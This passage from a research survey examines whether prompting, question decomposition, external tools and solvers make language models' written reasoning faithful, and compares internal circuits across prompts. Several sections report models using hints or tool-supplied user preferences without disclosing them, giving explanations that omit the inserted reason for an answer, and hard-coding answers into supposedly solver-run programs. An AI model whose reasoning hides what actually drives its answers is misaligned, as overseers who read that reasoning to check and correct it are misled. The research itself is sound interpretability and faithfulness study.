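
The drop in accuracy suggests that the new prompt may just have made the model less sure of its answers, as examples may have done to GPT-4 on TruthfulQA in the tests by Ley and colleagues.

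A more serious limitation than the test's size is that the model doesn't see the added instruction when it answers. For each removal, the published template shows only the review, the remaining steps and a request for the sentiment. In the causal graph, the added instruction therefore influenced the reasoning text DeepSeek wrote, but the prompt under which DeepSeek used that text was the same in both conditions. The test could not detect the effect of an instruction that makes the model rely on its steps only while the instruction is in the prompt, like "use the notes" in the invented program.

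Sentiment is also easy to classify without relying on the reasoning, because the words of a short review usually reveal the answer and the removal test shows the model the review again. The same study found that the necessity of reasoning steps varies greatly between tasks and models, so a prompt might have more influence on a task where the model needs those steps.

The study found that two particular wordings did not make DeepSeek-V3.2 strongly dependent on its written steps when it classified reviews. With one model, one task and 100 reviews, it can't establish that prompts in general have no influence on faithfulness. According to its limitations section, other prompting strategies might produce different behaviour. Somov and colleagues, who kept their instruction in the prompt while the model answered, got a large effect with Qwen-3 32B.

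### Asking the model to report hints

Other instructions ask the model to disclose what influenced it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* tested 11 models available in December 2025 on multiple-choice questions containing a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The hint was either a tag marking the option as verified or a remark that a user who is usually right believed it. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Telling them that their reasoning was being monitored raised this only to 21.8%. Explicitly telling them to check for hints, state them and say whether to follow them raised it to 100%.

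In a follow-up with seven kinds of hint, the figure was 85–90%. When the question contained no hint, models given the same instruction still appeared to report one in 68.2% of 220 trials.

Both the success rate and the false reports are hard to interpret because of how the study detected mentions. A program searched the text for words such as "hint", "tag" and "notice", and nobody checked its decisions by hand. A model that followed the instruction and wrote "I see no hints in this question" would count as having reported a hint. Some of the 68.2% counted as false reports may therefore be correct denials, and the 100% success rate may include texts that never identified the actual hint.

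The effect on answers doesn't depend on this word search. In a separate set of 660 trials, the disclosure instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Correct answers fell by 15.9 points and other wrong answers by 7.8, which together equal the 23.7-point rise in hinted answers. The whole loss of accuracy therefore matches a shift toward the hinted option, and doesn't suggest that the models reasoned worse in general. The instruction may have drawn attention to the hint, or its wording, which let models "follow or ignore" hints, may have made following one seem acceptable. The study didn't use the same questions in every condition, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

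Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as a political leaning, either in the user's message or in text returned by a tool. They used a judge model instead of a word search to measure how often the answer followed the preference without a decision to do so appearing in the reasoning. With the ordinary prompt, this was 3 to 21 percentage points more common in every model when the information was in the tool text than when it was in the user's message.

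Instructing models to attribute each piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer narrowed that difference in seven models and widened it in four. In all three Qwen 3.5 models and in GPT-OSS-20B, it narrowed mostly because the models more often used preferences in the user's message without reporting them. Only GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models showed the desired improvement, where unreported use of tool text fell (by 4.5 points for GLM 5.2) with no detectable rise for user messages.

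Unreported use of the preference can rise even if the model's reporting rate stays the same. For example, if half of a model's answers follow the preference and its reasoning reports this 60% of the time, unreported use is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of answers. If an instruction raises the share of answers that follow the preference to 70% and the reporting rate stays at 60%, unreported use rises to 28%.

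### Why a mention doesn't reveal the path

Even a perfectly measured increase in disclosure would not show that the answer now comes from the reasoning. Suppose a tag in the prompt marks option B as verified, and the model chooses B without mentioning the tag. When instructed to disclose influences, the model writes that it will ignore the tag, but it still chooses B. The disclosure rate has risen from 0% to 100%, but the tag may still influence the answer directly, as before.

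Alternatively, the model might write that it will follow the tag, and then choose B because of that sentence. The path has then changed, because part of the tag's effect now runs through the reasoning. Measuring the mediated effect could distinguish the two cases, but counting mentions can't. Zaman and Srivastava measured this effect for hints, but didn't compare it with and without a disclosure instruction. Gema and colleagues say that their measure concerns what the reasoning reports, not whether changing the reasoning would change the answer.

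A model can also base an answer on its reasoning and then explain the answer in some other way. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models almost always included a particular item in each list, such as Einstein. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that rejected this item out of hatred for humans. The item's frequency fell from over 99% to 26.4% for DeepSeek-R1, 8.1% for Qwen3-235B and 7.8% for Qwen3-8B, so the answer depended on the reasoning.

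When asked why they had left the item out, the models gave the inserted reason in only 5.1%, 17.9% and 1.0% of cases. With a more reasonable excuse, such as pseudoscientific groups misusing Einstein's name, the figures were 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%. How often the models reported an influence therefore depended heavily on what it was, even when it had changed most of the answers.

Whether a reasoning text mentions a hint also depends on chance. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many reasoning texts for the same question and kept those whose answer had moved to the hinted option. For Gemma-3-4B and a hint attributed to a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 such texts mentioned the hint was close to 90%, far higher than for a single text. For hints given by a tag or a black square, extra samples from the small models made little difference. So for at least some hints, a disclosure instruction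 could increase mentions just by making a model more likely to write a sentence it already writes some of the time.

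## Separate contexts and external tools

A model told to rely on its reasoning still has the question in its prompt, so it can answer directly from the question. Other methods withhold information at particular steps or have a program produce the answer. These methods can remove an arrow from the causal graph with certainty, because a model's output can't depend on text that isn't in its input.

### Subquestions in one context or several

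*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of reasoning in one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3. With ordinary reasoning, the model writes free-form steps and then picks an option. With subquestions in one context, it writes and answers simpler questions first. For example, to determine whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, it writes a subquestion about when The Shins formed and answers 1996, writes another about Paramore and answers 2004, and then picks yes. The original question is in the model's context throughout.

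With separate contexts, the model first writes the subquestions. It then answers each one in a fresh prompt that leaves out the original question. It can use those answers to write further subquestions, and repeats the process until it has enough information. A final prompt gives it the original question, the options and all the subanswers, and the model picks an option.

In the table, Q is the original question plus anything attached to it, such as a user's suggestion. X is ordinary reasoning, S is the set of subquestions, A is the set of subanswers, and Y is the final answer.

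| Method | Arrows | Removed by construction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | Q → X → Y, Q → Y | None |
| Subquestions in one context | Q → S → A → Y, Q → A, S → Y, Q → Y | None |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | Q → S → A → Y, S → Y, Q → Y | Q → A |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts removes the direct arrow from the question to the subanswers, but the arrow from the question to the final answer remains because the last prompt includes the question again. A user's suggestion in the question can still affect which subquestions the model writes and which option it picks.

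Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets, with worked examples in every prompt.

| Measure | Ordinary reasoning | One context | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy under a biased context (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

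The one-context version is the purest prompt change because it differs from ordinary reasoning only in its instructions, examples and format. The model's answer changed three times as often after a planted mistake as it did with ordinary reasoning. But the model needed hardly any more of its reasoning to reach its answer, and bias reduced its accuracy more.

The bias figures average two tests. In one, every example in the prompt had A as its correct answer, which made little difference to any of the three methods. In the other, the user suggested a wrong option, and accuracy fell by 21.3 points with ordinary reasoning, 29.1 with subquestions in one context and 9.2 with separate contexts. It fell by 16.6 with examples but no reasoning, so writing subquestions in one context made the model more susceptible to the suggestion than answering without reasoning. These figures are total effects,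 so they don't show how much of the suggestion's influence passed through the reasoning.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues still rate the one-context version as more faithful than ordinary reasoning, because they normalise the three measures and average them. Most of that advantage comes from the planted-mistake test, whose results may depend on how the text is laid out. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that sensitivity to corrupted reasoning depends on where the answer appears in the text. A subanswer such as "Paramore was formed in 2004" states its result openly, so a mistake planted there may be easier for the model to follow than one in the middle of a paragraph.

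Separate contexts did better on all three measures, but removing the arrow from Q to A doesn't by itself strengthen the arrow from A to Y. The scores could rise even if the model used its reasoning exactly as before. Steps written with the question in view may tend to support the option the model would have picked anyway, so removing them changes few answers. Subanswers written without the question are more likely to support a different option, so removing them changes more answers.

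The last prompt also puts the subanswers in the user's message, whereas the other two methods leave the reasoning in the model's own turn. A model may give more weight to statements that seem to come from the user, and the experiment doesn't distinguish this effect from that of separate contexts.

Withholding the question also lowered accuracy. With examples but no reasoning, the model scored 79.7%. Ordinary reasoning added 6.3 points to that, while reasoning in separate contexts added only 2.1. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original context.

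Missing context can also make a model look less biased than it is. In another test, users described their views before asking a related question. With separate contexts, 14.7% of answers went against the user's view, compared with 4.7% under ordinary reasoning (an unbiased model would do so about 50% of the time). But the model was openly reasoning about what the user believed, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues think the separate contexts helped mainly because the subquestions left those beliefs out. They don't count this result as clear evidence of greater faithfulness.

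The study covers one model from 2023, and no direct replication on newer models seems to have appeared. The closest later test of the one-context version is in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, where the one-by-one request to DeepSeek-V3.2 raised step necessity but lowered accuracy. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) instead studies whether decomposition helps models admit that they don't know something. It also suggests that newer models can usually write sound subquestions, since 103 of the 120 sets written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct were valid.

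### Letting code compute the answer

In the checklist experiments described earlier, Somov and colleagues also tried taking the last step away from the model. In chemistry grading, the model fills in the checklist as before, but then copies its marks into a call to an outside program, which counts them and returns the grade. If M is the checklist and T is the text of the call, the arrows are

$$Q \to M \to T \to Y, \qquad Q \to T$$

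The only arrow into the answer now comes from the call. The arrow from Q to T remains because the question is still in the prompt, and the model could send marks that differ from the checklist's.

With the external tool, the gap between the score before the edit and the strict score fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and task. In fact checking, it was at most 0.03 for all eight models tested. Two small models still had large gaps in chemistry, 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B, apparently because they had trouble writing a correct tool call. How much the tool reduced the gap is less certain than the final gap, because the gaps without the tool in this comparison don't match the main results. For Qwen-3 8B in fact checking, the two values are 0.63 and 0.41.

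Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap arose because models had difficulty applying the rule. The chemistry results fit this explanation, because most models graded poorly without a checklist and had little to gain by ignoring it. If a model copies eight marks correctly but gives a grade that doesn't match them, it has probably miscounted.

Code prediction suggests a different cause. In one example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace of its variables shows y = 4, and the output is 8. The researchers change the trace to y = 7, so a model that follows the trace should answer 14, while one that goes back to the function will still answer 8.

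The models that were best at predicting code outputs were often the worst at following the edited trace. Qwen3-235B predicted 71% of outputs correctly, but its answer matched the edited trace only 17% of the time. Falcon-3 3B predicted 31% correctly and matched the edited trace 41% of the time. A model that can work through a whole function can surely double 7, so the larger model probably bypassed the trace and computed the answer from the function. When the models had to send the trace to a program instead, the gap narrowed most for the Qwen models.

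The smaller gap doesn't by itself show which cause mattered more. Once the program produces the answer, a model can't miscount or bypass the checklist at that step, so the gap would shrink under either explanation. The differences between tasks and models suggest that both problems were present.

The tool also lowered average accuracy on three of the four tasks.

| Task | Model gives the answer | Program gives the answer |
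|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 28% | 29% |
| Fact checking | 59% | 50% |
| Table checking | 49% | 28% |
| Code prediction | 40% | 30% |

The answers depended more strictly on the intermediate text, which was often wrong. The direct path from question to answer had apparently been producing correct answers despite those mistakes. Falcon-3 7B judged 86% of the table statements correctly without writing a query, 56% when it wrote a query and gave its own verdict, and 20% when a program ran the query. Guessing between two verdicts would score about 50%, so many of its queries or calls must have failed to run.

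### Programs for a solver

Other systems have the model translate the whole problem into a program, and a separate piece of software, called a solver, works out the answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version.

In their method, the model writes code with comments that break the problem into subquestions. For a car park with 3 cars where 2 more arrive, it writes one line setting the starting number to 3, another setting the arrivals to 2, and a third adding them. An interpreter runs the code and returns 5. With P for the program, the graph is

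$$Q \to P \to Y$$

The method is designed as a causal chain. With OpenAI's Codex, it beat ordinary reasoning on nine of ten benchmarks, so the stricter structure didn't always reduce accuracy as it did in the tool experiment.

The guarantee covers only the arrow from P to Y. To decide whether an apple would sink in water, the model writes that an apple has a density of 0.75 and water a density of 1, and the program compares the two. If the model had already reached the answer "no", it could write a density that produces that answer, and the program would run the same way. Lyu and colleagues do not claim that the translation step is interpretable.

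In *Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic problems, a language model may also turn the solver's result back into ordinary language. The model could change the answer at this step, which would restore a causal arrow that the solver had removed. *Logic-LM* promises faithful reasoning only if the model formulates the problem correctly, but reasoning can be faithful without a correct formulation, because a mistranslated problem gives a wrong answer that still comes entirely from the program.

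Reasoning models have made the translation step harder to trust, because they can solve the problem before they write any code. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1 working out a travel plan in its reasoning, then writing a program that contained the finished plan. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B on scheduling, logic and planning problems. In 85% of them, the reasoning did some of the solver's work, even though the prompt told the model to leave it to the program.

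Most of the programs then computed the answer from scratch. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of the answer from the reasoning. Forty-seven of these printed an answer without computing it, and the rest either had some decisions hard-coded or searched in an order that led to the answer already found in the reasoning.

Whether the program searched independently mattered most when the answer in the reasoning was wrong. All 19 programs that printed that answer were wrong, while 32% of the 84 that searched independently were correct. But 37 of those 84 gave the same wrong answer as the reasoning. The model may have misread a constraint and carried the misreading into both the reasoning and the program, which would make it a common cause of both errors.

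Amonkar and colleagues also compared warning the model with hiding information from it. Two versions of a warning not to solve the problem in the reasoning each reduced the share of solver-like text by about a quarter. On one scheduling task, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 programs that only printed an answer when it had no warning, 0 with one version of the warning and 1 with the other. The number of programs with some decisions hard-coded rose from 11 to 15 under one version and fell to 7 under the other.

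To hide the information, they replaced every name, time and place with a placeholder, such as Person1 or T1, and gave the real values to the program only when it ran. They tried this on two scheduling tasks with GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B, and solver-like text fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 tokens per problem. The warnings reduced it by 32% and 18% on the same problems. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points with placeholders, which could be due to chance.

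If V is the set of hidden values and R is the rest of the problem, the graph becomes

$$R \to P \to Y, \qquad V \to Y$$

There is no longer an arrow from V to P, so the program can't contain an answer that the model worked out from the values. The method only works when a problem's values can be separated from its structure. Many questions, including the one about the apple, would make no sense without their details.

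### Model structure and system structure

All these methods change the causal graph of a system made up of a model and the code that builds its prompts and runs its programs. They don't change the model's weights or how it would respond if someone put the missing text back. When a model answers a subquestion without seeing the user's suggestion, its answer can't depend on the suggestion, but the suggestion might still influence the model if it could see it.

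For many purposes, only the behaviour of the whole system matters. A teacher who corrects a mark in a checklist wants the grade to change, and a program that counts the marks will change it. But the tool experiment can't show that the model now bases its own answers on the checklist, because the model no longer gives answers. If a prompt made a model use its reasoning while the question was still visible, that would be better evidence that the model's own behaviour had changed. The one-context subquestions tested this, with mixed results.

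Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, show how much a model's answers can differ from those of the system around it. They trained four small models to write each solution as a graph of calculations, which a program then ran. The models also wrote their own answer after the graph. In one set of school maths problems, the prompt redefined the arithmetic symbols, so that a + b might mean the usual sum minus 2, for instance.

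The system was built to take its answer from running the graph. For Qwen3-4B, that answer was correct under the new rules 44.29% of the time, but the answer the model wrote itself was correct only 0.20% of the time. In 42.0% of cases, the model's own answer was the correct one for the original problem, with ordinary arithmetic.

Senatorov and colleagues attribute this to memorised answers, since the original problems are public. But they kept the structure of each problem, so reading the model's graph with ordinary arithmetic would also give the original answer. The model may have done this, which would explain why its 42.0% is so close to the 44.29% of graphs that were correct. If so, its answers depended on the graph, and it failed only to apply the new meanings. Editing the graphs and checking whether the model's new answers match them under ordinary arithmetic would help distinguish the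 two explanations.

The divergence also occurs with ordinary operations. On a set of computer-generated problems that used them, the accuracy of the two kinds of answer differed by an average of 0.2 points after training, but the models' own answers agreed with the graph both before and after an edit in only 48.2% of cases.

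## Whether different prompts use different circuits

The network has the same attention heads, MLPs and connections under every prompt, but an answer may depend on only some of them. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a task, and two prompts could lead to the same answer through different circuits. Researchers have tested this by changing the network's internal values, mostly on tasks with single-word answers.

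### How researchers find and compare circuits

The search for a circuit usually starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give the example of "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". A model should favour singular verbs such as "is" after the first prompt and plural verbs such as "are" after the second. In a technique called activation patching, the researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs it on the first again with one component's output replaced by its value from the second run. If the preference for singular verbs drops, that component helped carry the information that there was one book.

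The drop is a mediated effect, like the one that Zaman and Srivastava measured for hints, but the mediator is now a part of the network instead of the reasoning text. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write it as

$$S(e, x, x') = E[Y(x, M_e(x'))] - E[Y(x, M_e(x))]$$

where x is the first prompt, x′ is the second, $M_e$ is the internal value at component or connection e, and Y is the model's preference for the right answer. If the preference is normally 0.8 and falls to 0.3 when one head is patched, that head's score is −0.5.

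A connection, or edge, runs from one component to a later one that reads its output. Llama-3.1-8B has about a million edges (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026, *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*), so patching them one at a time takes too long. Most studies instead estimate each edge's score by multiplying the difference in the edge's value between the two prompts by how sensitive the answer is to that value. They average the results over many pairs of prompts and keep the edges with the largest scores.

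To check the circuit, researchers hold everything outside it at the values from the second prompt and measure what share of the original preference remains. They call this share the circuit's faithfulness, but "recovery" is a clearer name because the share doesn't measure whether written reasoning is faithful.

The usual way to compare two circuits is to divide the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either:

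$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, they contain 140 different edges in total, so their overlap is 60/140, or 43%. If they share 80, their overlap is still only 67%.

### Alpaca's two price checks

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) began with possible algorithms instead of a list of edges. They gave Alpaca, an early open model with 7 billion parameters, a price range and a price, and told it to say yes only if the price was within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. It might have checked the price against each limit and said yes if the price passed both checks. Or it might have found the middle of the range and measured how far the price was from it.

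To test the first algorithm, they searched for directions in Alpaca's internal vectors that behaved like the two checks. Suppose the range is $2 to $6 and the price is $4, so both checks pass and the answer is yes. In another run the price is $1, and the lower check fails. If one direction represents the lower check, copying its value from the second run into the first should change the answer to no. The score is the share of such swaps after which Alpaca's answer matches the algorithm's prediction.

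The algorithm with both checks scored 0.86, and a version that represented only the lower check scored 0.90. Two alternative algorithms scored 0.70 and 0.72, not far above their random-direction baseline of 0.60.

The researchers then changed the prompt but kept the directions they had already found. Directions found with a range of $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on a range of $2.51 to $5.51. The two-check score fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 when they either put irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". With "True" or "False", the match weakened mostly in the last few layers, just before the answer, so the new wording seems to have changed how Alpaca expressed its decision more than how it reached it.

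A search this flexible can find directions that fit by chance. In a network with random weights, it found some that scored as high as 69%, but their scores fell to zero in every test with a changed prompt. The transfer to new prompts is therefore better evidence than the original scores. It supports the view that the model keeps using the same algorithm when an instruction changes slightly, though the study didn't test replacing the instruction with worked examples.

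### Instructions and examples for the same task

A user can ask a model for capital cities with an instruction, or with examples such as "Japan: Tokyo" and "Chile: Santiago". *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares these two methods using function vectors, which summarise what a few attention heads contribute when a model identifies its task.

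To build a function vector from examples, they first averaged each head's output over prompts that made the model do the task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was, and inserted the averages one head at a time. They chose the 20 heads whose averages most increased the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of those 20 averages, and adding it to the model's internal values can make the model do the task when the prompt gives no information about it.

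To derive vectors from instructions, Davidson and colleagues replaced the shuffled examples with unhelpful text, such as an instruction for a different task. In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on questions given without instructions or examples from below 20% to above 50%.

Instructions and examples shared seven of their 20 best heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is small but greater than chance. The best heads for instructions changed little with the length of the instruction or the kind of unhelpful text, so the difference from examples is less likely to be just noise.

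Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, as we would expect if they carried different information. But adding the same vector twice worked about as well for some models, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues say they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a task representation shared by prompts that give instructions and prompts that give examples. They converted each attention head's output into the words it most strongly promoted, and picked out the heads whose words described the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head in layer 16 promoted words like "cities" when the task was to name a capital, whether the prompt used an instruction or examples. The same head promoted words like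 "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker. On average across 17 tasks, 73% of these heads were common to both kinds of prompt.

The rule for counting heads was loose, since a head qualified if just one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts. The patching test is stronger evidence. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs under each kind of prompt and inserted those averages into a bare prompt, "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a prompt about Japan's currency didn't have the same effect.

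One study selected heads by their effect on the answer, and the other by whether their output read as a description of the task. The heads that Yang and colleagues found accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so other heads that differ between instructions and examples could account for the rest. Both results can therefore be right, and the two kinds of prompt probably use some, but not all, of the same heads.

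Yang and colleagues also found that prompts can change a model's accuracy without changing which heads it uses. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at naming antonyms varied by a factor of four across prompts. Prompts that led to correct answers activated the shared heads more strongly, and artificially strengthening those heads made some of the failed prompts work. In 14 of the 17 tasks, adding examples raised both accuracy and the number or strength of these heads.

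A prompt can also strengthen the attention heads for the wrong task. In one case, the examples paired Siri with Apple, and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea. When the model was then given "Bluesmobile" to complete, it gave a country, America, instead of the maker, Dodge. The Hwasong-6 example fits either task, and ambiguous examples like it weakened the heads for makers and strengthened those for countries.

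A prompt could make the answer depend more on the written reasoning by making the heads that attend to that reasoning more active. Comparing the lists of heads used under two prompts would miss this change, because the same heads could appear on both lists.

### Rewording and relabelling a prompt

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits that open models use to grade text. They reworded instructions, for example from asking how grammatically acceptable a sentence is to asking the model to rate its grammatical acceptability. In a second version, they also renamed the labels in the prompt, from "Sentence:" to "Input:".

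In Qwen2.5-7B, rewording the prompt had no detectable effect on the circuit for a task about whether one statement follows from another. The 200-edge circuits before and after rewording overlapped by 74.9%. To measure how much a circuit changes when only the data change, the researchers kept the prompt the same and traced a circuit on each half of the data. Those circuits overlapped by 65–70%.

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording generally changes a circuit about as much as resampling does. Their figures for 100-edge circuits are less uniform.

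| Model | Task | Two halves of the data | Reworded | Reworded and relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grammar | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Similar meaning | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whether a statement follows | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Grammar | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Similar meaning | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Whether a statement follows | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% |

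In four of the six rows, the overlap was 8 to 18 points lower after rewording than after resampling. The resampling overlaps (first column) come from halved samples, which should make those circuits noisier and their overlap lower. So rewording probably changed the circuit a little in these four cases.

Renaming the labels lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 28 points, a larger change than most rewordings produced, even though "Sentence:" and "Input:" mean nearly the same thing here. The components overlapped by 51–66% after relabelling, more than the edges did, so some of the change was in how the same components were connected. Layout may also confound comparisons between prompts with and without worked examples, because adding examples changes the layout as well as the content.

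Asking for a rating and asking for a yes-or-no answer used partly different circuits. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues found that the two circuits shared a part in the middle and later layers, followed by separate heads for each format. Of the 17 heads they analysed in Gemma-3-12B on grammar, three belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the yes-or-no circuit.

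They then copied the common part's values from a prompt whose correct answer was the top rating into a yes-or-no prompt whose correct answer was "No". If the common part holds the judgment, the answer should become positive. In Qwen2.5-7B, it became positive at least 99% of the time on four of five tasks. But on the task of judging whether one statement follows from another, it became positive less than 5% of the time in each of the other four models. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this mostly to the output heads, but they accept that the values they treated as common may also depend on the format. A stable judgment with a separate output stage fits the Qwen2.5-7B results well and resembles what happened in Alpaca, but the evidence for the other models is weaker.

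### Templates with almost no overlap

Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a far larger difference in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences, built from several templates, that tested whether a verb agreed with its noun. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Pythia-160M, another small model, also used different circuits for different templates, and both models did the same on two other tasks.

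In one case, Wu, Tonin and Cevher patched a circuit found on one sentence into another to make plural verbs more likely, but singular verbs became more likely instead. They argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because nobody can test every template.

The high overlap within each group makes noise an unlikely explanation. But the models are tiny, and the study traced circuits for single sentences, whereas the judging circuits were averages over many examples. An experiment by Rai and colleagues shows that an average can hide a difference between templates.

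Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two unrelated tasks. One was addition, and the other described which object was in which box, then asked about one of the boxes. They traced a circuit on each task and a third on an equal mixture of the two, then measured recovery. A recovery of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit.

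| Circuit found on | Recovery on addition | Recovery on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Nearly all of the mixed circuit's edges came from one or both of the other circuits. It works on both tasks, so researchers can't tell from its recovery scores that it combines two mechanisms. Finding one circuit with high recovery on two pooled prompts therefore doesn't show that both prompts use the same mechanism.

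Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as stories with two or three people, or with names or single letters. For each pair, they tested whether the circuit found on one variant worked on the other. Across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object listed had a recovery of 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

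These totals depend heavily on the box task, which supplied 101 of the pairs. All nine pairs from a task about continuing a repeated sequence transferred both ways. The margin for error covered chance variation in the test questions but not in the search for the circuit, so some of the one-way failures may come from a poor search. Many of the variants changed the question itself, which is weaker evidence about prompting than a new instruction for the same question would be.

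In the same study, the median overlap was 54% for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways, 55% for pairs that transferred one way, and 45% for pairs that transferred neither way. We therefore can't tell from an overlap of about 55% whether one circuit would do the other's job.

### The same head with different inputs

The same head can even function differently in two circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the information that heads receive, which it calls signals. In its main task, the model is given a story about two people and must name the one who receives something. In one story, Jack and Kelly go to a garden and Jack gives a basketball to someone, so the answer is Kelly, the second name. In another, Justin and Daniel work at a house and Daniel gives away a snack, so the answer is Justin, the first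 name.

In GPT-2 small, the same head in layer 9 moves the right name to the output in both stories. When the answer is the second name, Kelly, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the layer-9 head uses that mark. When the answer is the first name, this mark can't identify it, so the head relies on more general cues about parallel or repeated words. The signals in the two cases pointed in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity was negative).

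GPT-2's circuits divided cleanly by the order of the names and hardly at all by other wording. In Pythia-160M, they divided more by wording, such as whether the story began with "While" or "Then", so a rewording that doesn't affect the circuit in one model may affect it in another. In mGPT, a multilingual model, stories in four languages used shared components, but the signals were often specific to the language.

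The tracing is automatic, but the descriptions of the signals are less certain. A language model wrote the descriptions, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals had one that passed a statistical test. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the level at which the studies compare prompts.

| Level | What has to match | Evidence of stability | Evidence of change |
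|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The steps that lead to the answer | Alpaca's two price checks | GPT-2's way of identifying a name |
| Component | The heads and MLPs involved | 73% of heads that describe the task | 4–7 of the 20 best function-vector heads in common |
| Connection | The edges between them | Some reworded grading prompts | Relabelled grading prompts and GPT-2's verb templates |
| Signal | The information passed along | Many of GPT-2's signals for both name orders | The input to its name-moving head |

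Circuits for different examples of the same task overlap more when they are traced at a coarse level. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, traced circuits in five models on six tasks, first using whole heads and MLPs as the parts, then using individual MLP neurons. For each task, they built a common circuit from the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples. In the median case, it covered 88.6% of an example's circuit when the parts were whole heads and MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were neurons.

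The high figure for components is weaker evidence of a shared circuit than it appears. With the same tracing method, disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task almost as much as disabling the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The component circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 56%. If two prompts for one task overlap by about that much, they may only share parts that the model needs for nearly every task.

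The circuit found also depends on the tracing method. When two methods traced the same task in the same model, their component circuits overlapped by only 23%, less than the circuits one method found for two different tasks. Overlaps reported in different studies therefore can't be compared directly. Méloux and colleagues found that even exact patching scores for a single edge vary greatly from input to input, and that new samples, paraphrases and changed settings can produce different circuits. They recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the result varies.

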